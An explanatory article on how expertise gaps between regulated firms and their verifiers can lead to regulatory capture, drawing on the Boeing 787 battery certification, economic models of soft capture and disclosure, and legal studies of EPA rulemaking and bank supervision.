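# Expertise asymmetry between a regulated firm and its verifier as a route to regulatory capture

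## What an expertise gap is and what counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a firm or its industry causes a lasting shift in a verifier's decisions, away from the public interest and towards the firm's. A verifier is whoever checks the firm's claims, whether a government agency, an auditor on contract, or one of the firm's own employees acting for the agency. Popular accounts of capture mostly involve money, such as campaign contributions or the prospect of a good job for a friendly official, but capture can also happen without bribes or threats. A firm that builds a complicated product usually understands it better than the verifier does. A verifier who has to ask the firm what the evidence means may come to share the firm's view of the product.

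The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, was in that position with the batteries of the Boeing 787. In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it intended to use lithium-ion batteries. The FAA decided that its existing rules did not cover them well enough and wrote nine special conditions, one of which required a design that ruled out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". In November 2006 the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, short-circuited one cell of a charged battery by driving a nail through it. Smoke came out, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not fail. Partly because of that test, Boeing concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread, and it proposed a certification plan with no internal short-circuit test. The FAA approved the plan in January 2007.

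In January 2013, a Boeing 787 battery caught fire on the ground in Boston after a short circuit in one cell set off the other seven. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan with a failed battery. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had estimated that a battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when these two batteries failed.

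Earlier that year, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) had re-examined the nail test. GS Yuasa had used a battery without the electrical grounding it would have in an aircraft, and had not tested at the maximum operating temperature of 70°C. When the NTSB ran an ungrounded test at 70°C, the failure spread to every cell. Researchers supporting US Department of Energy car-battery programmes had found as early as 2000 that an internal short circuit could make a cell overheat uncontrollably, and that the overheating might spread to other cells. The NTSB thought the FAA might have seen the flaw in the plan if it had consulted these researchers.

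The FAA had the plan and Boeing's safety assessment, and the NTSB did not accuse Boeing of withholding anything. But according to a passage of the final report, reproduced in the mailing-list post *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, the assessment never discussed its key assumption, and reviewers at both Boeing and the FAA missed the omission.

An information gap exists when the firm holds facts that the verifier has not seen. An expertise gap exists when the verifier is less able than the firm to interpret the facts or to know which ones to ask for. A disclosure order can close an information gap, but it does little for an expertise gap and may make it worse, since somebody has to read whatever the firm discloses. In the 787 case, no disclosure order would have produced the result of a test that nobody had run. One rough way to tell the two gaps apart is to give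 the verifier's complete file to a qualified outsider. The verifier lacked expertise if the outsider finds what the verifier missed, and lacked facts if the outsider cannot get any further.

The case also shows that a firm can know more than its verifier and still not know enough. Boeing understood the battery's role in the aircraft better than the FAA did, but battery researchers had knowledge that both needed.

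### Three kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in how much they depend on the firm, and for what.

| Verifier | Who pays | Who chooses | What the verifier needs from the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Legislators set the mandate and the government appoints the leadership | Test data, explanations of the design, day-to-day cooperation |
| Paid outside auditor | Usually the firm | Usually the firm, sometimes from an approved list | The fee, the next contract, and access to records and staff |
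| Firm's employee acting for the regulator | The firm | The firm, under the regulator's approval or supervision | Salary, promotion, and nearly all information about the product |

The last row describes delegation, in which a regulator lets a firm's own staff make findings of compliance on its behalf. The FAA runs the best-known scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which delegates certification work to a company as a whole. Regulators delegate largely because of the expertise gap, since an engineer who works on a product every day already knows it well. But that engineer also depends on the firm far more than a civil servant does, so delegation narrows the expertise gap while making verification less independent.

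Having the firm's own employees review its work for the regulator may not narrow the gap by much. Boeing's authorized representatives and FAA engineers both reviewed the 787 safety assessment, and they missed the same thing. People who work inside a firm tend to pick up its assumptions along with its knowledge.

An outside auditor can know less than the employee and depend more on the firm's goodwill than the agency does. Whether this happens depends largely on the contract, especially on who can end it and who decides what the auditor may see.

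### What counts as capture

Modern capture theory starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can coerce people, which no company can lawfully do, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return, the industry offers political parties the votes and resources that Stigler said they need. Each ordinary voter loses too little from any one such bargain to justify the effort of finding out about it.

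Stigler's examples include the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served only one railway station to a payload of 14,000 pounds, and trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, to 7,000 pounds.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His argument also doesn't need an expertise gap, since the officials who set those truck limits may have understood freight well. Stigler wrote that criticising the federal railway regulator for favouring railways was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries, and that the cure was to change the regulator's political support and the commissioners' rewards. Even with those changes,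 an FAA engineer would not have known to ask for a grounded battery test.

Sam Peltzman, an economist who built on Stigler's work, concedes in an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation. That is also a problem for the theory's first claim, and Peltzman thinks the theory better explains what happens once an agency exists. Later scholars added a less material kind of capture, in which an industry convinces its regulators "to think like it" (Engstrom 2013).

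After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, commentators saw capture almost everywhere. Two Harvard scholars thought the evidence rarely justified the charge. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a consistent or repeated redirection of regulation from the public interest to the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

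- set out an account of the public interest specific enough for someone to prove it wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The last demand is the hardest to meet. An industry may benefit from a rule through drift, coincidence or an official's mistake, or because the rule is a good one. A motive for capture also proves little, since regulated firms nearly always have one. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, because such bodies tend with age to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one interested party expected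 capture.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. When capture is weak, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. They call influence "corrosive capture" when it makes rules or their enforcement less strict than the public interest requires. This is the kind to look for in a verifier, because a captured inspector approves too readily.

*The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) proposes an easier test. Safety statutes generally tell an agency to protect the public as far as it reasonably can, and industry generally wants less stringent rules. So if an agency keeps adopting the industry's proposals, Shapiro would presume capture and let the agency rebut that. This test works reasonably well for rule-making but badly for verification, because most products that reach a competent inspector may well comply. An inspector who agrees with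 the firm 98 times in 100 might be captured or might be correct in all 98 cases.

The Carpenter and Moss test suits verifiers better, and one part of it is easier to apply to them. People dispute what the public interest in freight rates is, but a verifier normally works to a written standard, so the benchmark can be the finding that a competent and independent checker would have reached with the same access. The requirement of intent is harder to apply. Carpenter and Moss say there is no capture unless the industry "actively and knowingly" pushes regulation away from the public interest. Taken literally, that excuses a firm whose engineers sincerely believe in their product and spend ten years persuading an agency to share their view. Sincere people probably exert much of the influence that comes from expertise. It seems better to require evidence that the firm deliberately tried to influence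 the verifier, but not that it knew it was wrong. This increases the risk of finding capture where there is none.

### Four routes from expertise gap to bent judgement

The firm's most direct route is to select the evidence, which it can do without lying. It knows which tests exist and which look worrying, and the verifier mostly sees the results the firm submits. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* uses the phrase "expertise monopoly" for cases where hardly anyone outside a company knows enough to be consulted, so regulators cannot easily tell whether the information they receive is slanted. On the 787, Boeing used the results of early tests, which the FAA had not required, to help decide which tests the FAA would later see.

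A firm can also help define what the verifier checks. The special condition on the 787 battery ruled out any uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. Boeing and FAA representatives later testified that they had counted only failures in which a cell vented with smoke and fire, a narrower reading than the words suggest. Firms also help to write standards. In 2006 the FAA chartered a committee to draw up a standard for lithium-ion aircraft batteries. Its members included the FAA, the armed forces, airlines, Boeing, GS Yuasa and Thales, the contractor for the 787's power-conversion system. The 2008 standard called for abuse tests but did not cover every peculiarity of a battery installed in an aircraft, and installation was part of the reason for the 2013 failures. Nobody has shown that the companies wanted that omission, but a verifier who knows less than the committee's members is poorly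 placed to notice it.

The need for access creates a different kind of pressure, because it can make a verifier less willing to object. An auditor who embarrasses a client may get less access the following year. Legal powers only partly help an agency, because it can compel a company to produce documents but will struggle to compel an engineer to help it understand them. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* presents a formal model of the extreme case, in which an agency can learn about its field only by monitoring the firm. Such an agency would lose its main source of knowledge if it quarrelled with the firm. The NTSB's account of the 787 contains no sign of this pressure.

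Finally, verifiers may defer to the firm's staff because they regard them as the real experts. The NTSB found that FAA certification staff "relied primarily on Boeing's expertise and knowledge" to decide which battery tests were necessary. The board called reliance on manufacturers a necessary part of certification and said it had historically worked. Deference to people who know more is often sensible, but it goes wrong when it extends to questions the firm's experts have not studied, or to questions in which their employer has a financial stake. A verifier with a wide expertise gap may not recognise either case. Shapiro adds that officials can come to share the industry's outlook while sincerely trying to protect the public, because most of what they hear comes from industry.

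### Telling capture from deception, error and shortage of staff

Besides capture, a bad approval can result from deception by the firm, an honest mistake by everyone involved, or too few staff at the verifier. These cases look much like capture from the outside, but their remedies are very different. Penalties deter deception, and independent specialists can catch honest mistakes. A bigger budget relieves a staff shortage, but if the verifier is captured, it may only pay for more people with the same outlook. Capture calls for changes in who pays and appoints the verifier, and in how long the same people deal with the same firm.

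Deception leaves the clearest evidence. A firm deceived the verifier if its internal records contradict what it told the verifier and the people responsible knew this. If the firm made an honest error, its internal records contain the same mistaken belief as its submission, and it has usually risked its own money on that belief.

A shortage of staff shows up in the verifier's own files as backlogs and unopened submissions. If the files show that a qualified reviewer had time to study an item and agreed with the firm, lack of staff is a weak explanation for that agreement. Mistakes that all favour the firm are weaker evidence of capture than they look. Honest mistakes might be expected to include some that are too strict, but an overworked agency that routinely approves what it cannot examine will err only in the firm's favour, even without capture.

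The most telling evidence of capture is how a verifier responds after someone independent has explained the problem in terms it can follow. A verifier that only lacked expertise will change its decision, or at least order the test, while a captured one will find reasons to discount the outsider, and will do so again the next time. Even then, the Carpenter and Moss test requires evidence that the firm worked to bring this about. There is no agreed scale for any of this. An article in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, notes a lack of metrics for capture and of qualified auditors who could apply them without bias.

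By these standards, the 787 battery looks like an honest error that an expertise gap allowed through. Boeing and FAA representatives both testified that they had believed only overcharging could cause uncontrolled heating. The error also hurt Boeing, because the FAA grounded the American 787 fleet. In its summary, *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, the NTSB attributed the incident to Boeing's failure to design against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA's failure to notice this. The NTSB had made five recommendations in an earlier letter, including that a panel of independent experts be involved as early as possible in the certification of any new technology, but it did not recommend more FAA staff. A single approval cannot show a lasting shift, and the companies' seats on the standards committee are at most suggestive of capture.

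Other cases, including the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, are more complicated, and one failing can cause another. For example, a firm can mislead an agency more easily when nobody there has time to check its claims. Shapiro counts the defunding of agencies among the pathways to capture and attributes it partly to anti-regulatory lobbying. If that is right, an agency may be understaffed because of capture even though nobody inside it has sided with the industry.

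## Economic models of a verifier who depends on the firm's evidence

Stigler explained why an industry would want a friendly regulator, but he said little about what each side knows. Since the 1980s economists have built models in which a regulator's main job is to find things out. The economists specify what each party knows and wants, then work out what each would do if it pursued its own interest competently. Such models can show how little capture requires, and in several of them capture happens without a bribe, a job offer or a threat, but they can't show how common it is.

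### Hiding what the regulator has learned

The standard model comes from Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991). It has three tiers: Congress, a regulatory agency and a monopoly firm. The firm knows whether its technology is efficient or inefficient, but Congress does not. Congress can see the firm's final production cost, which depends partly on how hard the managers work to save money, but it cannot see that effort.

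An efficient firm can profit from this ignorance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching a given cost target takes effort worth $12.5 million from the managers of an inefficient firm and $4.5 million from those of an efficient one. Congress has to offer $12.5 million, or an inefficient firm would refuse the contract. An efficient firm that passes for inefficient collects the same sum, which is $8 million more than its managers' effort is worth. Economists call that $8 million an information rent, because the firm earns it only when Congress doesn't know what the firm knows.

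Congress employs the agency to get rid of this rent. The agency discovers the firm's technology with probability p and otherwise discovers nothing. Laffont and Tirole suggest that the agency's investigation budget might determine p. The discovery is hard evidence, which the agency can show to Congress but cannot forge, so the agency can lie only by claiming that its search failed when it succeeded.

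The firm will pay for that lie only if the agency has proof that the firm is efficient, because an honest report would then cost the firm $8 million. If the agency has found nothing, it has nothing to hide. If it has proof that the firm is inefficient, the firm earns no rent whatever the agency reports. The firm's stake in collusion is therefore its information rent. If Congress knew what the firm knows, the firm would have no reason to influence the agency.

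The firm can reward the agency without giving it cash. Laffont and Tirole mention the hope of a later job, personal friendships, and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. Providing a benefit worth $1 to the agency through such favours costs the firm more than $1. If it costs $2, the firm in the example can offer favours worth at most $4 million to the agency. Congress can block the deal by making the agency at least $4 million better off when it proves a firm efficient than when it reports a failed search.

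Congress can also reduce the stake by setting an easier cost target. Suppose an inefficient firm can reach the new target with effort worth $8 million and an efficient one with effort worth $2 million. The rent drops to $6 million, and the reward that keeps the agency honest drops to $3 million, but Congress must accept higher costs from an inefficient firm. Laffont and Tirole prove that Congress does best to combine the two measures, so the threat of capture moves contracts somewhat closer to plain reimbursement of costs.

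In this solution nobody pays a bribe, because Congress has made sure that no bribe is worth paying. The harm comes from the weaker incentives. An efficient firm even earns a smaller rent than if it could not influence the agency. If the public can do without the product, Congress can instead refuse to deal with an inefficient firm at all. An efficient firm then gains nothing by posing as an inefficient one, so it has no reason to bribe the agency.

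Influence in this model also depends on what a group wants. The agency's only power is to withhold information, so it can help only groups that gain when Congress is uninformed. Laffont and Tirole show that customers who want more output at a lower price have no influence, even if they organise, because they need Congress to be well informed. A firm with a lot to hide can have influence because it gains when the agency withholds information.

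The model has no expertise gap between the firm and the agency. The agency fully understands whatever it finds, and only Congress lacks expertise. But the model does show why it is hard to tell a colluding regulator from an underfunded one. An honest agency with a tiny budget and a colluding agency with a large one both report that they found nothing, so a single report isn't enough to tell them apart. A long run of reports might be, because an underfunded agency would miss efficient and inefficient firms about equally often, while a colluding agency would keep producing the kind of proof that firms don't mind.

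### Capture without a bribe

Per Agrell and Axel Gautier thought this account relied too much on secret bargains, for which there is little evidence in Western countries. In their model, from *A theory of soft capture* (2010), the regulator can spend money on a study of the firm's costs, which is right more often than a guess but not always. The firm can give the regulator its own study for free, but that study is right less often than the regulator's would be. The political principal, who might be a minister, can see that the regulator has submitted a study but cannot judge its quality, and pays the regulator what a proper study would cost.

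The regulator does best to forward the firm's study and keep the money. The firm also gains, because less precise information about its costs leaves it a larger information rent. Neither side has to promise anything, so there is no agreement to enforce or expose. Agrell and Gautier call this soft capture and attribute it to a "congruence of interests". They add that a firm in this position would probably avoid bribes, since payments can be traced.

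The firm supplies a study only because the regulator could otherwise carry one out. If the minister cut the regulator's pay below the cost of a study, the regulator could no longer credibly threaten to do one, and the firm would send nothing, because any information reduces its rent. The more capable the regulator's analysts are, the more accurate the firm's study must be to keep them from doing their own. If the regulator is weak, the firm can submit something close to noise. Expert staff can therefore be worth their salaries even if they never run an analysis.

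Getting the regulator to do its own study is expensive, because the minister would have to tie the regulator's pay to how well the resulting regulation turned out. Agrell and Gautier put the payment, excluding any extra needed to outbid a bribe, at the cost of the study divided by the difference in accuracy between the regulator's study and the firm's. If the regulator's study is right 90% of the time and the firm's 60%, the payment is about 3.3 times the cost of the study. If the firm's is right 80% of the time, the payment is ten times the cost. So the better the firm's study, the less the minister gains by replacing it, and past a certain point a sensible minister tolerates soft capture, which is weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

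Paying a safety inspector for results would be harder still. The minister in the model soon learns what the firm is paid, but a certification error may take years to cause an accident, or may never cause one.

Agrell and Gautier give real examples. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had 2,300 employees in 1971 and 2,100 in 2004, while the workforce it covered grew from 58 million to 115 million. When OSHA regulated vinyl chloride in 1974, it relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. In Sweden, the association of electricity companies wrote rules on service quality, including repayments to customers for interruptions, and the regulator endorsed them in 2001. The Swedish parliament later pressed for independent rules, and the regulator's 2005 proposal drew on the structure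 and the amounts in the industry's version.

Soft capture could explain these cases, but a shortage of staff could explain them at least as well. A cost forecast can also turn out too high because firms find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. The difference between capture and understaffing matters because the regulator in the model has enough money for a study but skips it and keeps the money. Giving it more on the same terms would change nothing, whereas more money might well have helped OSHA, which had lost staff and budget for decades.

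### Arguments that the regulator cannot follow

*Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) presents a model, prompted by the financial crisis, that deals directly with the expertise gap. The title is a phrase the economist Martin Hellwig used to describe what had happened in bank supervision. From 1996 supervisors increasingly let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, and some banks' capital fell as low as 2% of their assets, measured without adjusting for risk.

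A bank in this model is either good or bad, and only the bank knows which. It wants to talk the regulator out of stricter rules. It searches for arguments, throws away the unfavourable ones and presents a favourable one. The regulator knows this, but he still learns something from the argument, because a good bank finds favourable arguments more easily. In one numerical example, half of all banks are good, and the regulator relents only if he is at least 60% sure that the bank is good. If he understands every argument, he can set his standard so that an argument that meets it is just enough to convince him. About 99% of good banks and 66% of bad ones then find an acceptable argument.

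Hakenes and Schnabel then introduce a regulator who understands less than the bank does. He could admit that he doesn't understand an argument, but that would ruin his reputation and reduce his future salary, so he accepts it. The more sophisticated the bank, the more often this happens and the worse his decisions become. This can happen even when he has plenty of time and the bank has neither lied to him nor offered him anything.

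Hakenes and Schnabel therefore suggest simpler rules (such as a plain capital ratio that anyone can check), a smaller gap in skill and pay between supervisors and bankers, or some protection for supervisors against career pressure. Rewarding their regulator for adverse findings, as Congress does in Laffont and Tirole's model, would not by itself help him follow the argument.

Fear for their reputation can bias regulators' decisions even when no complicated arguments are involved. The economist Clare Leaver modelled regulators who avoid tough decisions because an aggrieved firm will "squawk", meaning publicly expose a harsh decision as a mistake. According to the Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture*, the model's bias towards generosity grows as career concerns matter more. To compare two explanations, Leaver also built a version with a bribe instead of reputational worries. Agrell and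 Gautier report the findings from US state utility commissions, where less able regulators set more generous price caps and firms earned higher rents when regulators' terms were shorter. This partly supports the idea that regulators give way for fear of looking incompetent, although utility pricing is quite different from safety inspection.

### What a firm's silence reveals

In the models so far, the firm chooses what to submit and the regulator has to rely on it. A sceptical verifier can do better. According to *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that firms will disclose everything if nothing prevents them. Economists call this the unravelling result.

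Suppose product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each firm has proof of its own quality, which it can show or withhold but cannot falsify, and wants the highest rating it can get. If the verifier gave silent firms the average rating of 0.5, every firm above 0.5 would show its proof. The remaining silent firms would then average only 0.25, so a verifier that noticed this would lower their rating to 0.25. Every firm above 0.25 would then show its proof, and the average would fall again. The process ends only when the verifier assumes that a silent firm has the worst possible quality. A verifier that makes this assumption does not need the power to compel disclosure.

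The result depends on the verifier being sure that the proof exists. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers still withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. Dye argued that they can do so undetected because outsiders cannot tell a manager who is withholding information from one who has none.

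The example above shows how much cover. Let each firm hold proof of its quality with probability q, regardless of how good it is. Firms below some threshold t keep quiet, and so do all firms without proof. A firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well by speaking or keeping quiet, so the verifier must rate silent firms at t, and t must equal their true average quality. A fraction 1 − q of all firms have no proof, and these average 0.5. A fraction qt are hiding their proof, and these average t/2. So:

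((1 − q)/2 + qt²/2) / ((1 − q) + qt) = t

Solving for t gives t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q))/q.

| Chance that a firm holds proof (q) | Rating of a silent firm (t) | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

At q = 0.5, a firm can hide bad results and still receive a rating of 0.41, not far below the average for all firms. At q = 0.99, it receives 0.09. Even then, the verifier overrates the firms that hide their results, whose true average is half the rating they receive, and greatly underrates the few firms that have no results to show, which are on average as good as firms overall.

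Many verifiers can only pass or fail a product. Suppose the pass mark is 0.2 and every firm that can prove a pass does so. At q = 0.9, the silent firms average 0.24, so a verifier who reasons correctly passes them all, including those with failing results, which make up 18% of all firms. At q = 0.99, the silent firms average only 0.12, so the verifier fails them.

Expertise arguably works like a higher q, though this is an interpretation and not part of Dye's argument. A novice who receives no result for a test has little idea whether anyone ran it. An expert often knows that no firm could have reached this stage of development without running the test, and so treats a missing result as a bad one. The firm knows this too, so it is more likely to hand the result over.

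An expert knows for which tests q is high and for which it is low. If firms run about half of a set of tests, a novice must treat every missing result the same way, at q = 0.5. An expert who can tell the tests that firms almost always run from those they almost never run will rate silence at 0.09 for the common tests and at 0.50 for the rare ones. Firms with something to hide do worse under the expert, and firms that never had the evidence are no longer penalised for lacking it.

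Neither scepticism nor a disclosure order helps when nobody has run the test, as with the 787 battery. A firm that expects sceptical questions may even avoid running a test that could go badly, which keeps q low. A regulator can prevent that by making a specific test compulsory, since q is then 1 for that test and unravelling works again, but someone at the regulator has to know which test to require.

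A verifier may also know that a result must exist and still not hold its absence against the firm. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* describes a stock-market version of this, in which share prices don't fully reflect what a company's silence implies. Silence then lowers the price less than it should, so companies disclose less. A captured inspector would have the same effect on firms as a novice, but training would correct only the novice's mistake.

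### Complexity, and the cost of keeping industry out

A regulator has to learn which test to ask for. In Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, the agency can learn only from the firm, and the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants as the field becomes more complex.

McCarty's other result is that a firm invests less in regulating itself when it faces an agency that disagrees with it. The firm expects that if it develops better safety procedures, the agency will learn from them and can use that knowledge to impose rules the firm dislikes. Appointing a tougher agency in a very complex field may therefore leave the agency with less to learn from. This seems a real worry where the firm is the only source of knowledge, but less so where universities, rival firms or foreign regulators know something too, as the battery researchers did in the 787 case.

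McCarty takes complexity as given. *The Tragedy of Complexity*, a more recent model with an application to financial firms and their regulators, treats complexity as a choice and assumes that the people who have to understand the product have limited attention. In the model, products that people understand well become too complex, and products that they understand less well become too simple.

Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, argued that an agency can also be shielded too much from industry. Tai treats capture as a change in the regulator's preferences caused by the industry's efforts. Some of those efforts only win the regulator over, while others also produce information that improves the policy. An industry with no hope of winning the regulator over has less reason to produce that information, so an agency that nobody can influence may know less.

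Tai concludes that a legislature should generally prefer a regulator whom the industry can win over by supplying useful information to one who shares the legislature's views and is immune to capture. The preferred regulator starts out more hostile to the industry than the legislature is. Tai illustrates this with two sets of rules made by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

This is a good argument against cutting off all contact, but it only partly applies to verification. Tai's regulator makes policy under uncertainty, and industry may know things that nobody can order it to disclose. An inspector works to a standard and can often demand a particular test. If an inspector's outlook shifts a little with each product, that shift also affects later approvals, including those for which the firm has supplied nothing useful. Starting with sceptical inspectors seems sensible on either view.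 Whether they should be open to persuasion depends on whether they can tell an informative argument from a merely persuasive one, which is difficult when the expertise gap is wide.

### What the models can and cannot show

The models show that a regulator's decisions can favour a firm even when nobody has paid anyone or broken a promise. Showing that an agency's staff are honest is therefore a poor defence against a charge of capture. It does not support the charge either, because the models show only that such capture is possible, not how often it happens.

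The conclusions of these models also depend on their assumptions. *Soft regulatory capture* (Pflüger, 2020), a master's thesis supervised by Agrell, changed the soft capture model in several ways, for example by adding later audits or a regulator who dislikes being captured. Each change altered the conditions under which the political principal tolerates soft capture.

A more serious limitation is that most of these models assume the firm knows the truth about itself. Agrell and Gautier's firm knows that the regulator could produce a better study, and Hakenes and Schnabel's bank knows whether it is a bad one. The 787 battery does not fit this assumption, because the test that reassured the FAA had already reassured Boeing. Rewards for disclosure cannot get a firm to reveal what it does not know. Dye allows for a firm with no evidence, but that firm knows it has none, so it is better placed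 than a firm that is confident and wrong.

The models are also hard to tell apart in practice, because each ends with a regulator who approves what the firm wanted, but their predictions differ when budgets or rules change. Extra money for investigations should lead to more adverse findings in Laffont and Tirole's model, but not under soft capture unless the regulator's pay also depends on results. Simpler rules should help the confused supervisor in Hakenes and Schnabel's model but do little about a bribed one. A researcher could test these predictions on an agency whose budget or rulebook changed for reasons unrelated to the industry, but would need an independent way to tell which approvals were mistaken. Experiments on auditors can provide this, because the experimenter sets the right answer in advance.

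## Legal and field studies of how regulators come to defer

Legal scholars and sociologists have used dockets, interviews and technical standards to try to trace how officials come to rely on the firms they regulate. Economists' models, by contrast, start from assumptions about what a regulator knows and wants.

### Too much to read

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied the pollution rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). American agencies make most such rules by notice and comment: the agency publishes a proposal, anyone may comment on it, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final rule. Comments can be of any length or technical complexity, and the sender doesn't pay for the time officials spend reading them. Wagner argues that a party with enough money can gain control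 of a rule by supplying more information than anyone else can process. She calls this information capture.

Court rulings encourage firms and agencies to overload the rulemaking record. A judge may send a rule back if the agency ignored a significant comment or left an assumption unsupported, so firms that might sue put every possible objection on the record and the agency answers at length. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but Wagner found no case in which a court had rejected a rule because the agency's statement was too long or too hard to follow.

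Regulated firms can afford this, but their opponents mostly can't. An environmental group has less money than an industry and cares about far more rules. As the file grows, the group pays more to follow it and finds it harder to show donors what it has won. Once the group gives up, the agency loses the people most likely to point out the industry's weak arguments, and only the industry is left to threaten a lawsuit.

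Wagner says that information capture can overcome officials who are determined to resist it, and that it can happen when no firm is trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss require intent, so they would not count an unplanned flood of paper as capture, though it might have the same effect on the rule.

Industry exerts much of its influence before the public sees a proposal. An agency that substantially changes a published proposal has to start again, so officials prefer to settle difficult points with industry beforehand, and they need not keep a record of those conversations. In an interview that Wagner quotes, an EPA official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese that without industry's help the agency would write ridiculous rules because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". A corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation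 and giving it to the agency before it had really begun its own.

Wagner's main example is a mid-1990s rule on toxic vapours from chemical storage tanks. The EPA required most tanks to have lids with tight seals. It could have required continuous monitors or inspections with gas detectors to check the seals, but it required only that a company employee look at them once a year. A company that found a leak had 45 days to fix it, could give itself two 30-day extensions, and kept the inspection records on site. Twenty-two companies and industry associations had commented on the tank provisions, compared with two public interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The final rule, which also covered other equipment, was 223 pages long and dealt with more than a hundred disputed issues. It contained no explanation for the lenient inspections and no sign that anyone had objected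 to them.

Wagner can only guess why. The few opponents may have had too much else to read, or the EPA may have avoided points on which industry could claim to know more. The agency may also have given way on inspections to win agreement elsewhere, which would be ordinary bargaining. The EPA was also working to a legal deadline, so a shortage of time would explain the outcome nearly as well.

In a study of EPA rules on toxic air pollutants, Wagner and two colleagues found that the average rule involved 153 recorded contacts with industry before the proposal, 9 with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. The ratio of industry to public interest contacts is therefore about 220 to 1, although Wagner's text puts it above 700. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Sen. Warren’s Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking* quotes a ratio of 170 from the published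 version, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*. Industry also sent more than 76% of the comments on the published proposals. Between proposal and final rule, the EPA made on average more than ten changes that weakened a rule and two that strengthened it. Courts seldom had a chance to correct the imbalance, since Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that they reviewed only 8% of 90 such rules.

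These numbers establish the imbalance but not its cause. The studies, as Wagner describes them, don't compare technical rules with simple ones, and industry might dominate simple rules just as much because it has more at stake. Some of the ten weakening changes may have corrected real mistakes, and an agency that expects to bargain may open with a stricter proposal than it wants. Wagner also accepts that nobody can determine how much of the harm comes from information capture rather than from agencies' other troubles, such as shrinking resources.

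Murphy (2014) finds "substantial justification" for the concern that American rulemaking unduly favours industry over public interest groups, and discusses prompt, searchable disclosure of what people tell officials as one remedy. Disclosure would let outsiders see more of these communications, but it would also give them more to read. Wagner would rather have courts defer more readily to an agency when a balanced range of groups took part, and have the government appoint advocates for unrepresented interests.

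The problem is probably worse in certification than in rulemaking, because a certifier normally deals with the applicant alone from the start, without the opponents whose departure Wagner regrets. However, a certifier can often withhold approval until the applicant produces something readable, while the EPA could not demand this of the comments it received.

### Identity, status and relationships

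*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), by the legal scholar James Kwak, examines officials who come to agree with the industry they regulate. In the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators repeatedly adopted policies that banks wanted. Kwak doesn't think this proves capture in the strict sense, because officials had plausible reasons to believe that freer markets would make credit cheaper. But others disputed those reasons at the time, and Kwak suggests that officials sided with the banks partly because of influences unrelated to the evidence.

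One is identity. People more readily trust those they see as members of their own group, even when the group is arbitrary. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. Kwak also reports that in 2010, staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive mistook someone in the room for a member of the Bureau's team. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named one of the existing bank regulators.

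People also defer to those of higher status, even where that status is irrelevant. In another experiment, participants offered more money to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and from the 1990s academic prestige as well. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of the banks' risk models had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were wrong and new methods that famous economists supported. Kwak's regulator may accept in good faith an argument he can't follow, because people of high status believe it, whereas Hakenes and Schnabel's regulator accepts it because he is afraid to admit that he can't follow it.

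Officials find it harder to act against people they meet regularly. In early 2011, Gary Gensler, then chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said that probably more than 90% of the agency's 475 meetings over the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

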